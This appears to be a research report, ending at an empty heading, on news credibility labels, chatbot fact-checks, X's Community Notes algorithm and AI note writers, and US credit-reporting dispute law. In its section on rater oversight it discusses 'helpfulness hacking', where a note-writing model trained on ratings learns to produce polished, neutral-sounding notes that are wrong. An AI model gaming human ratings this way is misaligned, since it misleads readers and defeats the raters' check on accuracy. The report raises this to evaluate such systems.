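With warnings only, 38.3% of participants thought fact-checkers had approved the unmarked headlines, although the instructions had said that unchecked headlines would also be unmarked. When "TRUE" stamps were added, that share fell to 16.0%, and people no longer favoured the unmarked headlines. Warnings reduced sharing more for headlines that suited the reader's politics (from 33.7% to 16.7%) than for those that didn't (from 26.0% to 14.7%), which counts against the fear that partisans hold their views more firmly when someone contradicts their side.

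A warning lowered the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of one raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same however many headlines were checked, warnings would reduce the sharing of falsehoods overall only when they reached more than about 32% of false headlines (6.4 divided by 20.1). Based on the ratings in the first study, the threshold is nearer 21%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because readers who know that few headlines are checked have less reason to trust an unmarked one, as the 53% above shows. Participants in the second study were told that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

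A phone's owner may not know which items a credibility scorer checks. If it checks every item, readers are right to trust unmarked items more. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate scorer and 10,000 items, 9,320 are left unmarked and ten of those are false, so the share of falsehoods drops from 2% overall to 0.1% among unmarked items. A missing label is less reassuring when the scorer skips items. It may read text but not pictures, or English but not Tamil, or cover only a list of domains, and the user sees the same blank space beside a story that passed and one that the scorer never checked.

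Provenance marks can have the same side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

### Source ratings in real browsers

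In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested ratings of whole sites on people's own computers. In May and June 2020 they surveyed American adults through the polling company YouGov and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension then used red and green shields to mark sites in search results and social media feeds. The second survey had 3,337 respondents, and 968 participants also let YouGov record which sites they visited.

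Aslett and colleagues measured each person's news diet in five ways, including the average NewsGuard score of the news sites they visited and the number of visits they made to sites scoring below 60. The labels did not detectably change any of the five measures during the three to four weeks of the trial, or in early July, after NewsGuard began charging and the free labels stopped working. Every estimated effect was under 0.08 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The labels also did not change people's trust in the media or their belief in ten popular claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, six of which were false.

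The paper gives two different figures for how many people installed the extension. One is that 95% of the treatment group passed an automatic check that it was running, and the other is that 57% of those who finished the study had installed it. People who never installed it dilute the average effect, but even at 57%, an effect of 0.08 across the group would mean only 0.14 among those who had the extension.

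Most participants had little room to improve. In the weeks measured before the trial, more than 65% visited no unreliable site, and the average score of the news participants read was 87.6. They also had few chances to see the shields in search results, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

Among the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, the average score of the news they read did rise, by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in early July, relative to its starting level. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and a tenth of 968 is only about 97 people, split between those with the extension and those without. They suggest that the larger gain after the labels were removed reflects learning, which is possible, but in a group this small it could also be due to chance. They found no gain among older people, Republicans or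 people with weak digital skills, who tend to see more unreliable news. A trial of several hundred heavy readers of unreliable sites would settle the matter, and anyone proposing a default score should want one, because the score would be meant for those readers.

### Verdicts from a chatbot

The early evidence on AI verdicts is discouraging, but it comes from an old model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact checks, some saw ChatGPT's opinion under every headline, and some could press a button to see it. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 without web search, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false.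 Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. ChatGPT's opinions lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them and by 0.3 points when people could choose. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but some kinds of verdict had larger effects. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. People were also 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that it had correctly called true. The result for unsure verdicts rests on two false headlines and the one for wrong verdicts on four, so neither is much of a guide to the size of such effects on other news.

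Human fact checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. That doesn't show that people trust humans more than machines, because the human checks were also clearer and more accurate than ChatGPT's. DeVerna wrote them for the experiment, and each opened with a clear verdict and a remark on the publisher's reliability. ChatGPT's checks were vague and gave the right answer on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data a year later, in 2024.

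He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, used a much better system, GPT 5.1 with live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines before and after discussing each one with the chatbot. The chatbot opened with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", gave its reasons in under 300 words and cited its sources. The researchers gave it either a left-leaning or a right-leaning persona and limited it mostly to outlets on that side.

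Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. The only effect of politics was that trust rose less when a chatbot from the other side confirmed a headline from that side. Trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a conclusion. The design probably overstates the chatbots' effect, because the same people rated each headline before and after a compulsory conversation, and nobody rated the headlines twice without one. Some may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to.

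Short AI labels can be as powerful as conversations. In the 2025 experiment *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, people rated headlines that carried one of four ChatGPT labels, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Based on its published test statistics, the label accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings that other factors didn't explain. Political differences in how people responded to the label accounted for less than 1%.

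*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on warnings to decide which news to trust whether or not the warnings were correct. It suggests that people learned this habit when humans wrote the labels and were mostly right, and that they still apply it to systems that make more mistakes. If so, people will trust the first automated scores on phones partly because fact-checkers' labels were usually right.

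### One verdict for every reader

A default score would show everyone the same verdict, and readers also see one another's comments and votes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model how the two interact in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. In their model, each reader forms a private impression of a story, sees the AI's verdict and earlier readers' judgements, and then adds her own judgement. A signal that is right with probability p provides evidence of strength log(p/(1 − p)), and the strengths of independent signals are added together.

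Suppose a reader's first impression is right 60% of the time and the AI's verdict 80%. In log-odds, the impression has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41, and the verdict log 4, or 1.39, so the verdict counts as much as 3.4 impressions. A perfectly rational first reader will agree with the AI whatever she thinks of the story. Her comment gives the second reader no new evidence, so he agrees with the AI too. After 1,000 readers, the comments look like overwhelming agreement but contain no more evidence than the original verdict. If the AI was wrong, readers' justified doubts never appear. When readers are more accurate than the AI, early readers express their own impressions, which can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overturn it when it is right.

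Real readers defer to the AI less. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average reader gave the AI's verdict less weight than their own impression, but as much as three to six other people's judgements. Most participants would never follow the AI on its verdict alone, while a minority did so immediately. In simulations, trusting a weak AI too much did more harm than trusting a strong one too little. Showing different AI signals to different readers also kept the crowd's opinion more informative, which is another argument against building a single model into every phone.

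### Why surveys and browsers give different answers

In the survey experiments, everyone saw the label on a headline the researchers had chosen and immediately said whether they believed it. In the NewsGuard trial, people saw ratings only for sites they came across in their own browsing, and the main outcome was which sites they visited. A warning can work on everyone who sees it and still barely change the average news diet if few people come across unreliable news.

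Field evidence on warnings about single posts comes mostly from the platforms themselves. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post give up when they see a fact-checker's warning. In Spain, the figure is 59%. Some of these users would have given up anyway, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied AI-written Community Notes on X under real conditions, but it measured how helpful users rated the notes, not whether they believed them.

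The mix of true and false items matters too. Half the headlines in the studies by DeVerna and colleagues and by Pennycook and colleagues were false. If a warning reduces belief by the same amount whether or not it is right, then on a feed where 2% of items are false, the 95% accurate scorer in the earlier example weakens belief in 2.6 true stories for each false one. Readers would probably learn to ignore such a scorer in time, and then its correct warnings would stop working too.

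### A number, a reason or a positive mark

A label's wording affects how much it changes belief. In the first experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 of a standard deviation, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. There is little evidence on numerical scores shown alone, since Aslett and colleagues' participants saw coloured shields and the fact-checking experiments used words. NewsGuard's change from colours to an exact score may be an improvement, but we can't confirm that from these results.

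He and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings worked better when they included more detail or explained the process behind the labels. But a good explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The explanations made people more efficient, but the models were sometimes "convincingly wrong", as the paper's subtitle puts it. An explanation is therefore safer when it comes with a link that a doubtful reader can follow. Fewer than a third of Grok's replies on X had one in early 2026.

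The scorer's identity also matters, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false stories more than labels from news media, the public or an AI. He and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people with little trust in news organisations responded most to AI labels. A device that hides the scorer's name would withhold information that both groups use.

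Positive marks remove the implied truth effect, but "TRUE" stamps also reduced people's willingness to share unmarked true headlines from 40.9% to 35.2%. On a phone, this would hurt honest outlets that no scorer had yet examined, most of them probably small. An explicit "not checked" mark should be fairer. Pennycook and colleagues didn't test one, but in their model the implied truth effect comes entirely from people confusing unchecked items with approved ones, so a mark that prevents this confusion should remove the effect.

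Uncertainty is harder to display. A well-calibrated scorer should often report uncertainty, but participants in DeVerna and colleagues' study believed false headlines more when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. These answers often began by acknowledging that the claim was possible, which a hurried reader could take as mild support. "No evidence found for this claim" might work better than "this could be true", and it would be cheap to test.

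Labels that appear only on request reach fewer people. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, about half of those with a button to request ChatGPT's verdict used it for nearly every headline, and the rest used it for about seven in 40. When ChatGPT had correctly called a false headline false, people who pressed the button were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. But people chose when to press it, so they may have done so mainly for stories they were already inclined to believe, and then kept their opinion. Always-on labels reach everybody, but the 2% base rate makes false alarms a problem. It is probably best to show unprompted warnings only when the scorer is very confident, and to offer a fuller answer, with sources, to anyone who asks.

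### Do labels replace readers' own judgement?

One objection to default labels is that people will stop thinking about what they read and just look for the label. The experiments with wrong labels support this objection, because readers who judged the story for themselves would resist a wrong label more than a right one. Lu and colleagues' data also support it, since a minority of people followed the AI immediately.

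Other results suggest that people keep judging for themselves. Most participants in the same data gave their own impression more weight than the AI's verdict. In Martel and Rand's 21 experiments, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by only about a quarter, and one suggested explanation for the drop is that warnings make people examine headlines more closely. In the NewsGuard trial, the readers with the poorest news diets kept their gains after the labels disappeared, which is weak evidence of learning and no sign of dependence.

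Lu and colleagues note that people tell true headlines from false ones only modestly better than chance, so a reader who defers to a scorer that is right nine times in ten will usually end up better informed. Deferring does harm when the scorer is wrong, and neither a score nor a fluent explanation does much to help the reader notice the error. It is unknown whether people become worse at telling true headlines from false ones after years of using labels, since the NewsGuard trial followed people for only about six weeks.

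*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses data that include DeVerna and colleagues' headlines, argues for collecting people's judgements and the model's separately and then combining them, instead of showing people the model's advice first, which could influence their judgement. A person alone with a phone can't easily combine judgements this way, but a platform that gathers ratings from many users could if it asked them before showing them any verdict.

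## Can a crowd of users do the rating instead?

Community Notes on X relies on the combined judgements of many users. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a source, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme started in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch, and X began putting notes under ordinary users' posts in November 2022. By October 2026 it had collected 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, according to Wack and Warren. Meta, TikTok and YouTube now run or test their own versions. Community Notes covers only X, so a phone maker would have to recruit raters for the rest of the web. But it is the largest working alternative to a single scorer, and outsiders can study it because X publishes the code and the data.

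### How X chooses which notes to show

At first X counted votes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the switch from majority rule to a bridging algorithm to 28 February 2022. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers explains that they couldn't "just naively add up" the votes because the data and code were both public, and any group with enough accounts could have won.

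Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for someone who rates all notes generously. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness left over after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

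Raters' positions come entirely from their past ratings, not from any declared politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* says these positions still match ideology closely, with negative values for raters on the left and positive values for those on the right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides of zero "camps".

Fitting the model means finding the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 times the square of each rater or note term and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. Because the penalty on viewpoint factors is five times smaller, the fit favors viewpoint as the explanation for a rating. If one camp's loyalty can account for a note's ratings, the note term stays low. It rises only when both camps rate the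 note well.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main rule requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a note viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Some further checks apply, and since late 2025 a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

In a hypothetical example, two notes each have 48 "helpful" and 12 "not helpful" ratings, so a simple vote would treat them alike. The first note mocks a Republican senator's false claim about crime, and the second corrects the same claim with a link to the police figures. The example assumes that the overall mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for everybody, and that left-leaning raters are at −0.7 and right-leaning raters at +0.7.

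| | Mocking note | Note with police figures |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 48 helpful, 0 not | 24 helpful, 6 not |
| Right-leaning raters | 0 helpful, 12 not | 24 helpful, 6 not |
| Note viewpoint | −0.69 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For the second note, the viewpoints cancel out. Each favourable rating is 0.7 above the baseline and each unfavourable one is 0.3 below it, so the total is 33.6 − 3.6 = 30. Dividing by the 60 ratings would give 0.50, but Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra neutral ratings. The note term is therefore 30/69, or 0.43, and the note passes.

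For the mocking note, the values in the table predict a rating of 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.96 from raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.18 − 0.48 = 0 from raters on the right. The actual ratings were 1 and 0. Viewpoint explains the ratings almost entirely, so the note term is small and the note fails both tests.

The nine imaginary ratings also mean that a good note needs enough people to rate it. With the same 80% approval in each camp but only ten ratings, the second note would have a note term of 0.26, and it would need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had passed every other test and would reach 0.40 if more people rated them the same way. Among the older ones, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

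### Why Meta dropped its fact-checkers

Meta had paid independent fact-checkers to grade posts since 2016. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the programme in the United States and adopt notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that experts have biases like everyone else, that these biases affected what they checked, and that the resulting labels had penalised legitimate political debate. Mark Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they had created.

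Supporters of notes also argue that they are faster than professional fact-checking. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call professional fact-checking slow, limited in scale and distrusted by much of the public. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections that found the median fact check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

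The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), published before Meta's decision, makes the opposing case that readers need to know a fact check comes from "a reliable and vetted source". Professional fact-checkers work under their own names, with an editor and usually a corrections policy, while people who write notes use pseudonyms. Volunteers also depend on professionals, because notes about already documented misinformation often cite fact-checking sites. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may eventually leave its volunteers with less to cite.

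It is doubtful whether the crowd is less partisan. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that PolitiFact rates Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones. But contributors on X also flag Republicans' posts more often, and they prefer to write notes on their opponents. Here too, it is hard to tell bias from a real difference in accuracy. Users who request notes, by contrast, mostly pick Democrats' posts. Bridging doesn't affect any of these choices. It applies only at the last step, where a partisan author needs support from raters in the other camp.

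Meta's version has started slowly. Laprevotte reports that it publishes 6% of proposed notes. He also says the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded in March 2026 that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

### What notes do to a post

When a note does appear, people share the post much less. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites two outside studies. Slaughter and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. Another group found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts.

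The 46% cut applies only to reposts made after the note appears, and earlier work cited by Laprevotte found that about 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened by then. With a fifth of the reposts still to come, the cut removes about 9% of the total. This may be why another study he cites found that the gradual introduction of notes did little to reduce engagement with misinformation across the platform.

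Estimates of the delay vary widely. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours between a post and its note. Fortune (2025) reported a study that put the average wait at 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very late notes can raise averages like these considerably. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, the median wait among notes that received a verdict was about six hours, but the mean was over 20. Wack and Warren found that, on posts users had asked Grok to verify, the median displayed note arrived 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which had typically answered within a minute.

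A better rule for deciding when to publish notes could speed things up, but not by much. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes X has already published. Added to X's present system, the rule would have published 39% more notes over ten months. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours. Most of the wait is for people to write and rate the note.

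Most notes never appear. Of the 3.1 million notes in the October 2026 data, 267,538 (8.5%) had "helpful" status. About a fifth of all notes say the post is accurate, and X's rules don't allow it to display those. Excluding them raises the share to nearly 11%. Raters rejected few of the rest. In R Street's data, they had judged only 4.1% of human-written notes unhelpful, while 79.5% were still waiting for more ratings or for support from the other camp.

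A published note can also disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% later lost their status. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential accounts were the most likely to lose it. Display itself seems to cause some of the losses, because it brings in many new raters. People whose views resembled the note author's gave more support, and people with opposing views gave more negative ratings. A note that 60 volunteers had approved could then fail with a larger and more divided audience. X now fixes a note's status two weeks after it is written, so late campaigns can't remove it, but by then the post is usually no longer getting much attention.

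### Software that writes the notes

Few people volunteer to write notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted 30,000 to 40,000 people writing at least one note each month in 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. Li and colleagues, who include X staff, proposed in 2025 that language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. In their view, trust in the system depends on who rates the notes, not on who writes them.

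They also proposed training the models on the ratings. One model would learn to predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft. The system would use those predictions to calculate the expected note term and reward the writing model for raising it.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller and colleagues describe three entry checks on a bot's 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will like them. None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. Once a bot is admitted, raters' judgments determine its daily limit. Its hit rate is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

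The first field evaluation, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from one AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of this difference, because bots could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, and their notes collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher note term, 0.21 against 0.18.

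R Street found a much bigger advantage for AI across the whole programme, with 18.0% of AI notes displayed against 8.9% of human ones. Part of the gap arises because the bots can only write notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes said the post was fine and so could never be displayed. Without those, the human rate is about 11%. The AI advantage was small on identical posts, so much of the remaining gap may arise because the bots are better at choosing posts that raters will want a note on.

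Bots soon wrote a large share of the notes that readers see. Shortly after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review counted eight AI accounts writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them. That figure covers only notes that X displayed, though it is often repeated as "half of all notes". Indicator described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By June, however, X itself was the largest operator. Its bot, the Community Writer, which runs on versions of Grok, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones that month, according to Miller and colleagues.

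### How much the raters can catch

The Community Writer's figures for 2 to 29 June show how the work divides between software and people. These are for the largest pool of posts it draws on:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the pool | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts will get a note | 116,649 |
| Writing model drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Filtering models let a note through to raters | 8,981 |
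| X displays a note | 946 |

People saw a proposed note on 1.3% of the posts, and about one in ten of those posts ended up with a displayed note. So raters still decide which notes appear, including the bot's. People can also write notes on posts that the software drops. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI-written proposal.

But getting a note past the raters now takes less of their time. Miller and colleagues report that the bot's notes used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of the displayed notes, so each displayed note from the bot needed about a quarter as many ratings as one from anybody else. Some of the saving comes from a model that checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. X's team presents this as respect for volunteers' time, which is fair, since nobody wants to rate hopeless notes. It also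 means that several models trained to predict people's approval have already screened the notes they see.

Ten ratings are effectively the minimum for display, and the data don't show whether any of those ten people opened the source. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that learns to get good ratings writes polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. If ten people judge a note by its tone and the presence of a link, such a note will pass. Raters' complaints about AI notes don't show how often this happens. In R Street's data, the most common reason for an unfavourable rating was that the post didn't need a note (50.6% for AI notes, 42.4% for human notes). One bot, for example, correctly identified a meme character but missed the joke. The high share of such complaints could mean that the bots rarely get facts wrong, or that raters notice a pointless note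 more easily than a false one.

A rater in doubt might also ask Grok, which would use a model closely related to the one that wrote the note. Grok could then repeat the note's mistake.

X has started to let raters do more than vote. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which raters can suggest changes and the AI revises its draft. A rater who knows the subject can now help correct a factual error instead of only giving the whole note a low rating.

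On this evidence, human rating still works as a check on bias, rudeness and irrelevance, but it is unproven whether it still catches factual errors. The best-known accuracy audit, in which medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, came out in 2024, before any AI writers had joined the program. X's open data would make a new audit fairly cheap. Experts could check a random sample of displayed notes without knowing whether a person or a bot had written them.

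### Agreement and truth

The note term measures how helpful people find a note after allowing for their viewpoints. Like NewsGuard's points, it isn't a probability that something is true. Agreement between camps is still good evidence, because opponents have different reasons to make mistakes and quickly notice each other's. The vaccine audit supports this, and Wack and Warren's figures for posts that users had asked Grok to verify support it more weakly. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true or false, about four in five were on posts it had called false. Many of the notes on posts it had called true added context without disputing the main claim.

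In the same data, only 7% of the posts that Grok judged false carried a displayed note. The rest might have had no note, a note with too few ratings, or a note that the camps disagreed on, and a reader can't tell which. A missing note also doesn't mean that a post is accurate, because X can't display notes that confirm a post. Contributors had written 2,981 of these on the questioned posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X has said that it plans to let them qualify for display, but its code still excluded them in 2026.

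Both camps can also agree on a myth, in which case a note repeating it can pass and a correct note challenging it will struggle. And because the model has only one scale of viewpoint, it can miss groups that disagree about something else. For example, supporters of a diet might rate notes about it the same way whether they are on the left or the right. Their approval would then count as agreement across camps even if every doctor on the platform objected, as long as there were fewer doctors than supporters.

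Contested politics is the hardest case. R Street found that X displayed 5.7% of human notes on political topics, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. Some of the political notes were surely bad, but the algorithm also hides a correct note if one side refuses to accept it, just as it hides the mocking note in the example. An election official's accurate correction of a fraud claim could stay hidden as long as the claim's supporters kept rating it down.

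## What does credit-reporting law do about errors, and would its rules transfer?

Nobody has a duty to recheck an accurate note on X when one camp keeps voting it down, but a person with a mistake in her credit file has more protection. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the private companies that keep such files must show her what they hold, recheck ("reinvestigate") any entry she disputes, usually within 30 days, and remove it if they can't confirm it. The Act is more than fifty years old, so there is plenty of evidence on how well it corrects scores that private companies calculate about people.

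### One wrong debt

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because all three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, listed a $240,000 student loan that her ex-husband owes on her reports (ProPublica, 2026). Her case involves nearly every part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the law, compiled the full text in *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018).

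Under section 1681g, a bureau must show Sheppard everything in her file on request, along with its sources and who has obtained a report on her in the past year (two years for employers). This doesn't include her score, but a separate rule lets her request it, with the range of possible scores and up to four factors that lowered hers.

Section 1681e(b) requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A wrong entry alone doesn't break this rule, so Sheppard would have to show that careless procedures put the loan on her report or kept it there.

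If a lender refuses an applicant or charges her more because of her credit report, section 1681m requires the lender to tell her so, name the bureau, give the score it used, and explain that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. Without this notice, many people would not know which file to check.

The dispute procedure is in section 1681i of the U.S. Code. Once Sheppard disputes the loan, the bureau has five business days to pass on her evidence to the furnisher, the company that reported the debt. It has 30 days to finish investigating, or 45 if she sends more material during that time, and it must consider whatever she sent. If the entry is wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau has to correct or delete it. A deleted entry can return only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must then tell her within five business days. At her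 request, the bureau must notify anyone who received the report with the disputed entry in the past six months, or two years for employers.

If a disputed entry stays on the report, the consumer can add a short statement, which the bureau may limit to 100 words, and later reports must mention the dispute. The bureau can drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, but it must tell the consumer why.

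Under section 1681s-2, furnishers may not report a debt that they know, or have good reason to believe, is wrong, and they must investigate when a bureau sends them a dispute. Consumers can sue only over the duty to investigate. Sheppard therefore has a right to sue only if the dispute goes through a bureau, even if a letter sent straight to the lender is well documented.

She should have won quickly, because the loan's account manager had confirmed that she wasn't responsible. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to a federal regulator, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail and enclosed the account manager's letter. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her.

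She sued in January 2026. If the bureaus were careless, section 1681o entitles her to her actual losses and her lawyer's fees. If they broke the law wilfully, section 1681n adds punitive damages and lets her claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss. Without the fee award, few errors would cause large enough losses to be worth a lawyer's time.

### What the bureaus got in return

Congress also protected the bureaus from some lawsuits. Under section 1681h(e) of the U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers*, a consumer can't sue a bureau, furnisher or lender for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information she learned through the Act's disclosures, unless somebody supplied false information with malice or a wilful intent to injure her.

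People rarely sue over a secret file because they don't know what is in it. Without this protection, a bureau that had to open its files would be giving people the evidence to sue it. Consumers gave up some larger claims over honest mistakes, and in return they got a free recheck and a right to sue under the Act if the bureau handled the file carelessly. How well this trade serves them depends on the quality of the recheck.

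### How many files are wrong

Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports, and Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the main study to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. Trained helpers went through 2,968 reports from the three bureaus with 1,001 people, looking for mistakes that might affect their credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a mistake to dispute it, then pulled the reports again and had the scores recalculated.

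| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

The last row matters most because a better risk tier usually means cheaper loans. Most errors had small effects. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 saw a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 a change of more than 100. The rate is lower when counted by report instead of by person, with 2.2% of reports containing an error that could change the price of a loan.

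The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This is practical, but it lets the bureaus judge their own accuracy. A true debt counts as an error if the bureau deleted it after the lender failed to respond, and a false debt counts as accurate if the bureau refused to change it.

A follow-up study shows how much the second problem might matter. Interviewers reached 121 of the 179 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2015). The FTC found that 37 of them now accepted the entries as correct, while 84 still thought at least one was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. The 84 may have been mistaken, but nobody independent checked. Reassuringly, deleted information came back in only two cases, about 1% of those with corrected reports.

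### Disputes by the million

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards consumers' complaints to companies and publishes the outcomes. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million were about credit reporting. Companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, and 51% with only an explanation.

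The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers more than 4.6 million complaints that the agency sent to the three bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025. In about 52% of them, the consumer complained about inaccurate information or a failed investigation and said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. The CFPB also found that the bureaus had used some replies more than 1,000 times, word for word or nearly so.

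Consumer lawyers have long argued that bureaus reduce a dispute letter and its enclosures to a short code, send the code to the furnisher and accept whatever comes back. ProPublica's staffing figures make this plausible. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people answering disputes over 38 million entries. If each worked 2,000 hours and every entry reached a person, that left about 32 seconds per entry. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

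The bureaus reply that many disputes are junk. Credit-repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries, including true ones, and the CFPB also blames social-media influencers and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf. This is a real problem, but the bureaus' filters also catch honest people. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and one bureau returned more than 90% of them. Since people can complain about several bureaus at once, this bureau more likely defines fraud broadly than attracts nearly all the fraudsters.

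### The position in 2026

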